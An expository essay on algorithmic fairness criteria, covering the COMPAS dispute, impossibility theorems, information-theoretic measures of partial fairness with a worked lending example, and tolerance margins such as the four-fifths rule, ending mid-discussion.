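# Degrees of Fairness: What Partial Satisfaction of a Fairness Criterion Means and How to Read Trade-offs Between Criteria

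## Fairness criteria and the question of partial satisfaction

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictive decision systems, which base decisions on statistical predictions, treat people fairly, and in particular whether they treat groups such as men and women fairly relative to each other. A bank, for example, wants to lend to applicants who will repay. It uses the records of past borrowers and what it knows about an applicant, such as income and credit history, to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay, and lends if the estimate is high enough. The estimate is usually a number, called a score, and the lowest score that qualifies for a loan is called the threshold. Hospitals, employers and courts use similar systems to predict illness, job performance or a new arrest. The score may come from a machine-learning model or from a clerk using a points table.

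Every such system makes mistakes, and those mistakes may affect some groups more than others. Researchers have therefore proposed fairness criteria, which are conditions that compare groups and that a system either meets or fails. Similar conditions already appeared in work on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. Most fairness criteria are exact equalities between percentages, which real systems rarely satisfy. Lenders and regulators usually deal with systems that come close to one criterion and miss another by a wide margin. It is far from obvious whether a system halfway to a criterion is half fair, fair enough, or unfair.

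### Rates and criteria

In the lending example, applicants are creditworthy if they would repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members who are creditworthy, and its selection rate is the share who get a loan. The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan, and the false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants who are refused. The false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. The predictive values are instead calculated among applicants who received the same decision. The positive predictive value is the share of borrowers who repay, and the negative predictive value is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

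The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. Both are calculated from the number of creditworthy people who got a loan, but the true positive rate divides that number by all creditworthy applicants, and the positive predictive value divides it by all borrowers. A "positive" prediction can also be unfavorable to the person it describes. In criminal justice, it is usually "high risk".

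In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce dozens of proposed fairness criteria to three basic ones. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) still lists these three as the prominent criteria. Below, R is the prediction, A is the group and Y is the true outcome.

Independence holds when the prediction is statistically independent of the group (R ⊥ A). For yes-or-no decisions, this means equal selection rates across groups, also called statistical parity or demographic parity. One argument for it is that all groups have an equal claim to the good being allocated. But equal rates don't guarantee that decisions are made with equal care. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but chooses diligently in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen hires perform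 worse, which gives their whole group a bad track record.

Separation holds when the prediction is independent of the group among people with the same true outcome (R ⊥ A | Y). For yes-or-no decisions, this means that true positive rates and false positive rates must both be equal across groups, which is why many authors call it equalized odds. Separation treats the outcome as a measure of merit. A lender may accept more people from a group with more creditworthy members, but creditworthy applicants must have the same chance of acceptance in every group. The criterion also draws attention to who is harmed by the system's errors.

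Sufficiency reverses the roles of prediction and outcome. It holds when the outcome is independent of the group among people with the same prediction (Y ⊥ A | R). Calibration is stricter because it also requires each score to equal the actual rate in each group, so exactly 60 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.6 must have the property. A score from 1 to 10 can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated if each score corresponds to the same probability in every group, such as 60 percent for a 7. Replacing each score with its probability then makes it calibrated. Ordinary training often comes close to sufficiency even when nobody aims for it, because a model that predicts well tends to get the probabilities right in each group it can detect.

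For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency means that groups have equal positive predictive values and equal negative predictive values. Many discussions cover only the first condition, called predictive parity. Even a calibrated score can violate predictive parity once a threshold turns it into decisions, because the accepted members of one group may have higher scores on average than those of another.

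### The COMPAS dispute

A dispute over COMPAS, a widely used risk tool made by the company Northpointe, helped bring these criteria to a wider audience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the dispute also set off the modern literature. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, partly from a questionnaire, and does not use race as an input. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, a May 2016 investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) accused the tool of bias against black defendants.

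ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares scores with records for 7,214 defendants, counting a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above 4 as high risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had high-risk scores. Among those who reoffended, 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had low-risk scores. The scores therefore did not satisfy separation, which requires these error rates to be equal across groups.

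Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding outright. Its defence rested on predictive parity, and ProPublica's own counts support it. Among defendants labelled high-risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were later arrested again, so a judge could interpret the label in nearly the same way for both groups.

The two sides agreed on the data and disagreed on the criterion, but both verdicts were also judgements of degree. Northpointe's supporters had to count a gap of 4 percentage points as equality, while ProPublica counted a gap of more than 20 as bias. Chance could just about explain the 4-point gap in samples of this size. Sufficiency also requires equal rates among defendants with low scores, of whom 65 percent of black and 71 percent of white defendants were not arrested again. Chance could hardly explain that gap. Chouldechova (2017),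 in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, accordingly describes COMPAS as "(approximately) well-calibrated", a description that depends heavily on its qualifier.

Tests of separation and sufficiency both use the recorded outcome as the true one, but the data here record only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some defendants with no recorded reoffense will therefore have reoffended without being caught, and if police catch members of one group more often, a test of either criterion may give misleading results.

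### Why the criteria conflict

Could a better tool have satisfied both sides? Chouldechova showed that it could not, with a short piece of arithmetic. Take a group with base rate p. The wrongly selected members make up a share FPR × (1 − p) of the group, and the rightly selected ones a share (1 − FNR) × p, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Among selected people, the ratio of wrong to right selections is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and rearranging gives

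FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds in every group, for any yes-or-no decision rule that selects some people who have the property. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the only term on the right that can differ between them is p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group has the property. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ in proportion to those odds, unless the predictive value is 1, which means there are no false positives.

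In the Broward data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, which gives odds of about 1.06 and 0.65. Even with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, black defendants who did not reoffend would have been about 1.6 times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high-risk. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS labeled a larger share of black reoffenders than white reoffenders high-risk.

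A designer can choose which measure differs between groups. A tool can have equal predictive values and equal false positive rates, but only if its false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would then have had to miss around 70 percent of black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. The result concerns calibration within each group and two balance conditions that extend separation to scores: people who have the property must receive the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

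The core of the proof equates two expressions for a group's average score. Let x be the average score of people who lack the property and y the average score of people who have it. The balance conditions require each of these averages to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, because at every score the share of people with the property equals the score. The average score is also (1 − p)x + py, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = p(1 + x − y). With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, x must equal both 0.5(1 + x − y) and 0.3(1 + x − y). This is possible only if 1 + x − y = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and other solutions exist, such as giving everybody the base rate as their score.

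Independence also generally conflicts with separation and calibration when base rates differ. A group's selection rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where TPR is the true positive rate. If a rule meets separation, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so unequal base rates produce unequal selection rates unless TPR equals FPR, which makes the rule no better than random selection. Calibration conflicts with independence more directly because it ties each group's average score to its own base rate. Barocas and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes with different base rates, no two of independence, separation and sufficiency can hold together except in degenerate cases, such as a prediction unrelated to the outcome or one that makes no false positives.

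Raghavan, in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, stresses that the theorem applies to human judges as much as to algorithms, because the difficulty comes from predicting risk, however it is done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Ben Green and Lily Hu, who hold that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness confuses statistical measures of fairness with fairness itself. This objection is strong against anyone who treats the three criteria as definitions of fairness, but weaker against someone who thinks each criterion tracks something that matters, since that person still has to decide what to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend no way of resolving the conflict, but they show that all three of their conditions can be nearly satisfied only when the data are close to one of the two exceptions.

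### From criterion to metric

A system either meets a fairness criterion exactly or fails it, and exact impossibility results concern this exact satisfaction. A fairness metric measures how far the system is from meeting the criterion. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, write the standard group criteria in a common form, in which some measure M takes the same value in group a and in group b. The simplest metric is the difference between the two values, which is zero when the criterion is met. A ratio or a more elaborate function would also work, so a single criterion can have many metrics. COMPAS, for example, fails separation, with differences between groups of about 21 percentage points in false positive rates and 20 in false negative rates.

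Reading such a number as a degree of fairness, an amount of what people care about, takes another step. Context sometimes helps. Chouldechova considers an imaginary sentencing rule that gives the maximum penalty to every defendant labelled high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who will not reoffend, the average extra penalty for black defendants is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With a gap of 0.21 and penalties ten months apart, that is about two months in jail, an amount whose seriousness people can debate. But the multiplication does not show whether a gap of 0.21 is twice as unfair as one of 0.105, or how it compares with a gap in some other metric.

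### Two lending policies

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in group A, of whom 500 are creditworthy, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 300 are. The lender can choose between two policies.

| | Policy 1, group A | Policy 1, group B | Policy 2, group A | Policy 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
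| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

Policy 1 meets separation exactly. In group B it approves 240 of the 300 creditworthy applicants and 140 of the 700 who would default, so 63 percent of its 380 loans are good. In group A, 80 percent are good, so predictive parity fails by 0.17. Policy 2 meets predictive parity exactly, with 75 percent of loans good in each group, but it fails separation because true positive rates differ by 0.05 and false positive rates by 0.15. It does not fully meet sufficiency, because its negative predictive values differ between the groups. Neither policy meets independence, since selection rates differ by 0.12 under Policy 1 and 0.22 under Policy 2.

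It is hard to say which policy is fairer, or by how much. Their accuracy is nearly the same, with 1,600 of the 2,000 cases decided correctly under Policy 1 and 1,590 under Policy 2. Policy 1 meets more criteria exactly, because it satisfies separation in full, but that count won't persuade a lender who cares most about what an approval means. The sizes of the gaps are also hard to compare, because the 0.17 is a difference between shares of borrowers and the 0.15 is a difference between shares of people who would default, and it is unclear why a point of one should count as much as a point of the other. Creditworthy applicants in group B have a better chance under Policy 1, but it also produces 240 bad loans, compared with 195 under Policy 2, which matters to an investor.

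The lender could also apply Policy 1 to a randomly chosen half of the applicants in each group and Policy 2 to the rest. On average, the gap in false positive rates would be 0.075 and the gap in positive predictive values about 0.09. This mixture meets none of the criteria, but it is closer to separation than Policy 2 is and closer to predictive parity than Policy 1 is. Someone might reasonably call it the best compromise among the policies, while someone else might say that it wrongs people in two ways instead of one. This disagreement cannot be expressed by listing only which criteria each policy meets and fails.

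Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, defined degrees of fairness by how much information predictions, outcomes and group membership carry about one another. In experiments on three standard datasets, they found that independence and separation can improve together, even though no useful predictor can fully satisfy both when base rates differ. Their normalized scale runs from 0, where a criterion holds perfectly, to 1, where unfairness is maximal. They left open what a value between these extremes means and how to interpret a trade-off in which a system gains on one criterion and loses on another, as happens when the lender moves from Policy 1 to Policy 2.

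## Degree as information about group membership

For Hertweck and Räz, a lender meets independence if the lending decision provides no information about the applicant's group. The better someone could infer the group from the decision, the larger the violation, which they measure in bits, a unit from information theory.

### Information in bits

An observer who knows only that an applicant was drawn at random from two equally large groups has one bit of uncertainty about the applicant's group, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the lender approves 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B, an observer who learns that the applicant got a loan can be 90 percent sure that the applicant belongs to group A, and one who learns of a refusal can be 90 percent sure of group B. About 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the decision has removed 0.53 bits. This reduction is the mutual information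 between decision and group. It falls to 0.03 bits if the lender approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, and to zero if the selection rates are equal.

The entropy of a variable X measures the uncertainty about it and is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where the sum runs over the possible values of X. H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z), and it is symmetric, so I(X;Z) = I(Z;X). The conditional version, I(X;Z|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|W,Z), is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows W.

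With R for the prediction, A for the group and Y for the true outcome, the three criteria become:

- independence: I(R;A)
- separation: I(R;A|Y)
- sufficiency: I(Y;A|R)

Each quantity is zero exactly when its criterion holds. Hertweck and Räz say that a predictor satisfies independence "to degree d" if I(R;A) is at most d, and likewise for the other two. Their degree is therefore an upper bound on the violation, and a low degree is good. A predictor that satisfies independence to degree 0.02 also satisfies it to degree 0.5, so a comparison of two systems has to use the quantities themselves. (Their scale from 0 to 1 comes from dividing each quantity by an entropy.)

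### Two decompositions and an identity

The three quantities are not free to vary separately. The reason is the chain rule of information theory: what two variables together reveal about a third equals what one of them reveals, plus what the other adds for someone who already knows the first. It makes no difference which of the two comes first. Applied to what R and A reveal about Y, this gives

I(Y;R) + I(Y;A|R) = I(A;Y) + I(Y;R|A).

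The second term on the left is sufficiency, so

sufficiency = −I(Y;R) + I(Y;R|A) + I(A;Y).

Hertweck and Räz call the three terms on the right accuracy, balance and legacy. Accuracy is how much the prediction reveals about the outcome in the whole population, and balance is how much it reveals on average within the groups. Legacy is how much group and outcome reveal about each other before anyone predicts anything. The same steps, applied to what Y and A reveal about R, give

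separation = −I(Y;R) + I(Y;R|A) + I(R;A).

Accuracy and balance appear in both equations, while the last term is legacy in one and independence in the other. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

separation − sufficiency = independence − I(A;Y).

The lender can change the first three quantities by choosing another policy. The legacy term depends only on the applicants and on how the lender records their outcomes. The values for the two lending policies, in bits, are as follows.

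| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, I(Y;R) | 0.268 | 0.245 |
| Balance, I(Y;R\|A) | 0.257 | 0.226 |
| Legacy, I(A;Y) | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Independence, I(R;A) | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Separation, I(R;A\|Y) | 0 | 0.018 |
| Sufficiency, I(Y;A\|R) | 0.020 | 0.011 |

Under Policy 2, separation minus sufficiency is 0.007, and so is independence minus legacy. Under Policy 1 both differences are −0.020, apart from rounding.

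Policy 2 violates sufficiency only among the applicants it refuses, since approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. Of the 500 people it refuses in group A, 25 percent would have repaid, compared with 12.5 percent of the 720 it refuses in group B. If we already know that an applicant was refused, learning their group therefore gives us about 0.018 bits of information about whether they would have repaid. Refusals make up 61 percent of all decisions, so the average over all applicants is about 0.011 bits.

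The identity also implies a trade-off, since independence plus sufficiency equals legacy plus separation. Legacy is 0.030 bits and separation cannot be negative, so the violations of independence and sufficiency must add up to at least 0.030 bits under any policy this lender could adopt. Policy 1 is exactly at that minimum. As long as the lender keeps separation at zero, any reduction in the independence violation increases the sufficiency violation by the same amount.

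The information view is attractive partly because it measures all the violations in bits, with a fixed rate of exchange between two of them. The earlier gaps, 0.17 among borrowers and 0.15 among would-be defaulters, had no common unit. But the exchange rate is a fact of arithmetic, and it doesn't follow that a bit of one violation is as bad as a bit of the other.

### Which criteria improved together

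Because the decompositions share terms, pushing down one violation might push down another. Hertweck and Räz tested this in 2021 with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability. They used three standard datasets:

- German credit: 1,000 people, with creditworthiness as the outcome and sex as the group
- ProPublica's recidivism data: 6,167 people, with rearrest within two years as the outcome and race as the group
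- Adult income: 30,162 people, with an income above $50,000 as the outcome and race as the group

The researchers trained the model to minimize its prediction error plus a penalty, which was one of the information terms multiplied by a weight. They raised the weight from 0 to 100 separately for each criterion's term, for the balance term, and for the accuracy term, which had a minus sign.

Penalizing a violation usually reduced it. This worked for independence on all three datasets. For separation, it worked on two of them, and on the Adult data only at low penalty weights. Sufficiency improved only marginally, probably because ordinary training had already brought the models close to it.

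Penalizing the independence violation also improved separation, and vice versa. Separation and sufficiency had no such mutual benefit. Penalizing the sufficiency violation improved separation only on the German data, and the other combinations gave mixed or negative results. Penalizing balance, which the two criteria share, reduced the models' accuracy so much that it cancelled the benefit.

The joint improvement of independence and separation is real but weaker than it sounds. Independence is one of the terms that make up separation, so improving independence also improves separation unless the other terms offset the change. A model can also always improve both by becoming less informative. If it gives everyone the same score, it satisfies both perfectly but is useless. A lender therefore needs to know how much each step reduces accuracy. Hertweck and Räz point out that they tried only simple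 weightings, and that a better combination of weights for accuracy, balance and independence might still improve separation and sufficiency together.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, explain more exactly where the violations overlap. They start from everything that prediction and outcome together reveal about a person's group and split it into four parts, none of which can be negative. One part is unique to the prediction and another is unique to the outcome. The redundant part is available from either of them alone. The synergistic part is available only to someone who knows both. The familiar quantities are sums of these parts:

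- independence = unique to the prediction + redundant
- separation = unique to the prediction + synergistic
- sufficiency = unique to the outcome + synergistic
- legacy = unique to the outcome + redundant

One of their hiring examples has two equally large groups with equal shares of qualified people, and the model hires every member of the privileged group and nobody else. Knowing the decision is enough to identify a person's group, and qualification carries no information about it, so the whole bit of information about group membership is unique to the prediction. Independence and separation are each violated by 1 bit, and sufficiency holds.

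In the other example, half of each group is qualified, and the model hires the qualified members of the privileged group and the unqualified members of the other. Hiring rates are equal, so the decision alone gives no information about the group. But the decision and the person's qualification together identify the group with certainty, which is 1 bit of pure synergy. Independence holds, while separation and sufficiency are each violated by 1 bit. The separation violation is the same in both examples, although one employer hires nobody from one group and the other hires only that group's unqualified members.

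The equations do not determine the sizes of the four parts without one more definition. For their calculations, Hamman and Dutta use one by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues. It considers all hypothetical populations that have the same joint distribution of group and prediction as the real one, and the same joint distribution of group and outcome, while the relationship between prediction and outcome may vary. The information unique to the prediction is the smallest value of I(A;R|Y) across these populations.

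The lender's Policy 1 meets separation, so no information about the group is unique to its decisions and none is synergistic. The decisions carry 0.011 bits about the group, all redundant with repayment, and another 0.020 bits are unique to repayment. Under Policy 2, 0.030 bits are redundant and none are unique to repayment, so the decisions carry all the information about the group that repayment does. Another 0.007 bits are unique to the decisions, and 0.011 are synergistic.

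This also shows why adding up the three violations is a mistake, even though they share a unit. The sum counts the unique part of Policy 2 under both independence and separation, and the synergistic part under both separation and sufficiency. This makes Policy 2, with 0.066 bits, look more than twice as unfair as Policy 1, with 0.030. Without the double counting, the totals are 0.048 for Policy 2 and 0.030 for Policy 1.

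Hamman and Dutta derive several theorems from the split. For instance, if independence holds, the sufficiency violation is at least as large as the separation violation. The simpler identity already implies this, so the split is mainly useful for diagnosis. They also trained neural networks on the Adult data, this time with gender as the group, where group and outcome share 0.037 bits. Penalizing the independence violation left 0.012 redundant bits and 0.024 bits unique to the outcome. When they penalized all three violations together, all 0.037 bits became unique to the outcome, so independence and separation held and the sufficiency violation was the full 0.037 bits. A model that gave everyone the same answer would produce the same figures, so they are not evidence that the model was still useful.

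### Do bits have a practical meaning?

So far the bits have come from definitions. Hamman and Dutta use a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s to give unique information an "operational meaning", which describes what someone can do with it. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) explains that one variable is at least as informative as another about a target if any strategy that uses the second can be copied using the first, possibly with added randomness. Someone who has the first variable can then do at least as well as someone who has the second in every decision that depends on the target.

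Under Policy 2, for example, we can invent a repayment record for each applicant from the lending decision alone, by marking approved applicants as creditworthy with probability 0.955 and refused applicants with probability 0.045. In the invented records, as in the real ones, 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B are creditworthy. The lending decision is therefore at least as useful as the real repayment record for guessing an applicant's group. The best simple guess is right 61 percent of the time when based on the decision and 60 percent when based on the repayment record. Under Policy 1, the best simple guess based on the decision is right only 56 percent of the time.

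The theorem explains when unique information is zero, but not how to interpret a value such as 0.007 bits. Venkatesh, Gurushankar and Schamberg (2023), in *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information*, show that the amount of unique information limits how much worse a decision-maker can do with one variable than with the other, but the limit may be loose. More bits also do not always mean better decisions. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) shows that the information Shannon's measure captures can differ from the information that matters in Blackwell's decision problems.

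Tian and Shamai (2025), in *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain*, call the decision-theoretic justification "far from satisfying" and offer another. In their interpretation, a transmitter sends messages to two receivers, and synergy is the extra transmission rate the receivers gain by pooling their signals, or a lower bound on that gain. This interpretation is precise but hard to apply to lending, where nobody transmits group membership in long coded messages. The definitions are also unsettled. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026), for example, uses a different one, in which redundancy is the most information someone can have about the target without outperforming any single source on any decision problem.

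A degree of independence is more useful in practice when read as a guarantee about later decisions. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) consider data that one organization prepares and others use for their own decisions, and prove that the number of bits these data contain about group membership limits the gap in selection rates under any decision rule that uses only the data. For two equally large groups, a standard inequality shows that the gap is at most √(2 ln 2 × bits). A credit score with 0.01 bits of information about group membership could then never lead to a gap above about 0.12, whatever threshold a lender chose.

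*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves a similar result for separation. Among people with the same outcome, the violation in bits limits the average dependence between predictions and groups that any test from a broad class could detect. These guarantees are useful to a credit bureau that cannot know how lenders will use its scores. They matter less for a decision already made, because anyone with the data can then measure the gaps directly.

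Bits do not measure how much a decision-maker loses by satisfying a fairness criterion. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) compares two sources of data for a decision-maker who must satisfy separation. In a lending version of this comparison, half of each group is creditworthy. One credit check is wrong for 10 percent of applicants in each group. Another is never wrong in group A but is wrong for 20 percent of applicants in group B. A lender who simply follows either check makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases.

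The first check already satisfies separation, but following the second violates it by about 0.11 bits. Suppose the lender sees only the second check's result, and approves applicants with probability p₁ after a good result and p₀ after a bad one. Would-be defaulters then get a loan with probability p₀ in group A and 0.8p₀ + 0.2p₁ in group B. These probabilities are equal only if p₁ = p₀, so to remove the violation the lender has to ignore the check, and is then wrong half the time. A lender who also knew each applicant's group could remove it by adding errors in group A, and would then be wrong in only 20 percent of cases.

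### Does the information wrong anyone?

Each of the three quantities can be tied to a complaint people might make. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) explains sufficiency in terms of whether someone reviewing an algorithm's decisions would want to know a person's group. I(Y;A|R) is how much the reviewer would learn from knowing the group. Under Policy 2, a reviewer of refusals would want to know, because a refused applicant from group A is twice as likely to be creditworthy. That gives the reviewer a reason to treat two refused people differently because of their group.

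Under separation, people with the same outcome, such as creditworthy applicants, have a complaint if decisions about them still carry information about their group. The difference in creditworthiness between the groups cannot justify this. More generally, *People are not coins* (2022) argues that predictions from group statistics inevitably violate people's right to be treated as individuals. Group fairness can then guarantee that the resulting harms and benefits fall proportionally on the groups.

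Information measures one wrong, disclosure, quite directly. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) studies attackers who infer a sensitive attribute from a model's predictions, and finds that group fairness helps to prevent this. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) likewise treats a cap on the information between output and group as a limit on both unequal selection and privacy leakage. Bits are a sensible unit for someone whose religion or illness could become known through a decision. But most people who complain about unfair lending object to being refused the loan, not to the risk that the refusal will reveal their sex or skin color.

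The number of bits is a poor guide to that complaint. It doesn't show which group is selected less often, since swapping the selection rates of two equally large groups would leave the independence violation unchanged. It also depends on the sizes of the groups, even though members of a small group have as much reason to complain as members of a large one. If group B made up 1 percent of applicants instead of half, and Policy 2 treated everyone as before, the independence violation would fall from 0.037 to 0.0014 bits. Dividing by the uncertainty about group membership raises this to 0.018, about half the original value.

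A degree measured in bits also leaves out the stakes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses differences in rates instead, but even these must be multiplied by what is at stake before the degree to which decisions satisfy predictive parity matches the degree to which they satisfy an egalitarian standard. In lending, the stake is the difference between what a loan is worth to a borrower who repays and what it is worth to one who defaults.

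A lottery shows the difference between information and treatment. Xu shows that the best trade-offs between accuracy and separation may require choosing at random between two predictors, with the result of the draw counted as part of the output. Suppose the lender flips a coin for each applicant to choose between Policy 1 and Policy 2. The separation violation is 0.009 bits, the average of the two policies, if observers can see the result of the flip, and about 0.004 bits if they cannot. Each applicant's chance of a loan is the same either way, but observers can infer more about group membership when they see the result.

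The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) raises a deeper objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Hu describes people who all have a risk score of 8 but differ by race, age and sex. The predicted outcome occurs for 80 percent of each racial group, each age group and each combination of race and age, but for 92.5 percent of men and 67.5 percent of women. The sufficiency violation among these people is zero bits if A stands for race or age, about 0.07 bits if it stands for sex, and 0.13 bits if it stands for all three together.

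One of them, Emily, is white, female and 20 years old. Hu finds that what her score means for her depends on which of her groups we consider. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration by race solves it only if race is the right reference class for everyone, which is very unlikely.

Hu concludes that no purely statistical criterion can show that an algorithm treated someone unfairly "in virtue of" membership in a group. The algorithm scored Emily by combining all her features, not as a woman or as a white person, and a statistic about women describes a collection of such scores. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads 0.07 bits as an amount of wrong done to Emily. It is less serious for someone who uses the number as a diagnostic, since Hu allows that a violation can be a reason to look for other kinds of unfairness. A violation can still matter to someone who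 thinks that groups themselves have claims.

The same amount of information can have very different moral significance depending on where it comes from. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, consider a view on which independence is required if and only if differences between groups in the predictive features result from unjust social disparities or measurement errors. In the lending example, group and creditworthiness share 0.030 bits, whether employers kept group B out of good jobs for generations, credit bureaus record its repayments badly, or neither happened.

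## Degree as a margin within which a criterion counts as met

A lender that approves 50.0 percent of one group and 49.6 percent of another has not met independence exactly, but most people would say that it treats the two groups equally, not that it is slightly unfair. On this view, a fairness criterion comes with a tolerance, the largest departure that still counts as meeting it. A system passes if it is within the tolerance and fails if it is outside, and the exact size of the gap does not otherwise matter.

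The best argument for allowing a margin is that approval rates vary by chance. Suppose every applicant in two groups of 1,000 has exactly a 50 percent chance of getting a loan. The lender will approve the same number of people in both groups less than 2 percent of the time, and the approval rates will typically differ by about 2 percentage points. If the recorded rates had to be exactly equal, nearly every lender that treats the groups alike would fail.

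Some real gaps are also too small to matter much. With a true gap of half a percentage point, the disfavored group gets 5 fewer loans per 1,000 applicants. That is a real loss, but no applicant would notice having a 49.5 percent chance of approval instead of 50 percent, and the lender could probably do more good by fixing something else.

Institutions also need to know when to act. An employer wants to know whether a hiring test is likely to lead to a lawsuit, and an agency with thousands of complaints has to decide which ones to investigate. Learning that a test violates independence by 0.03 bits helps neither unless someone has decided how many bits are too many. Tolerances can also allow compromise, because criteria that can't all be met exactly may all be met within a margin.

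### A minimum ratio

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, express the tolerance as a minimum ratio γ (gamma) between group rates. For the false positive rates of groups f and m, the condition is

min(FPR_f / FPR_m, FPR_m / FPR_f) ≥ γ.

Taking the smaller of the two ratios makes the order of the groups irrelevant. If γ is 1, the rates must be equal, and if γ is 0, there is no constraint. The same formula works for selection rates, true positive rates and predictive values. The tolerance could also be a maximum difference, although this may change whether the criterion counts as met.

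The ratios for the two lending policies are as follows.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (independence) | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| True positive rate (separation) | 1 | 0.93 |
| False positive rate (separation) | 1 | 0.40 |
| Positive predictive value (predictive parity) | 0.79 | 1 |

If γ is 0.8, Policy 1 meets separation but narrowly fails independence and predictive parity. If γ is 0.75, it meets all three, while Policy 2 still fails independence and separation. A lender who accepts the wider margin has a clear reason to prefer Policy 1 that the exact criteria did not provide, but that reason depends on the choice of γ.

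Baumann and Heitz offer a moral argument for choosing a criterion, but not for choosing γ. To choose a criterion, they ask what benefit a system distributes, what could justify unequal shares of it, and whose unequal chances matter. Their example is deciding which defendants to release, using ProPublica's recidivism data. They argue that the main injustice is detaining people who would not reoffend, so false positive rates should be equal, while differences in wrongful releases don't count as unfair. For γ, they refer only to factors such as existing regulations and what stakeholders require.

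The example also shows what choosing γ involves. The most accurate rule is right in 66.8 percent of cases. It detains 35 percent of the black defendants who would not reoffend and 21 percent of the white ones, a ratio of 0.6. Equalizing both rates at 30 percent lowers accuracy only to 66.2 percent, so accuracy alone gives little reason to tolerate any gap. But equalizing the rates also means detaining 9 more of every 100 white defendants who would not reoffend and 5 fewer of every 100 such black defendants. Justifying a tolerance would require weighing these people's interests, which the ratio does not include.

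### The four-fifths rule

The best-known tolerance comes from American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII covers such practices even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, a rule lawyers call disparate-impact liability.

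The ruling left open how large a disparity has to be. California's fair employment agency adopted an 80 percent test in 1972, and by the end of 1976 the federal agencies had two competing sets of guidelines. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission replaced them with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, the agencies explained that they wanted one set of principles consistent with the law and accepted professional standards for testing.

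The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). An employer calculates the selection rate for each race, sex and ethnic group and compares it with the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally treat a rate less than four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, and they generally don't if the rate is more than four-fifths.

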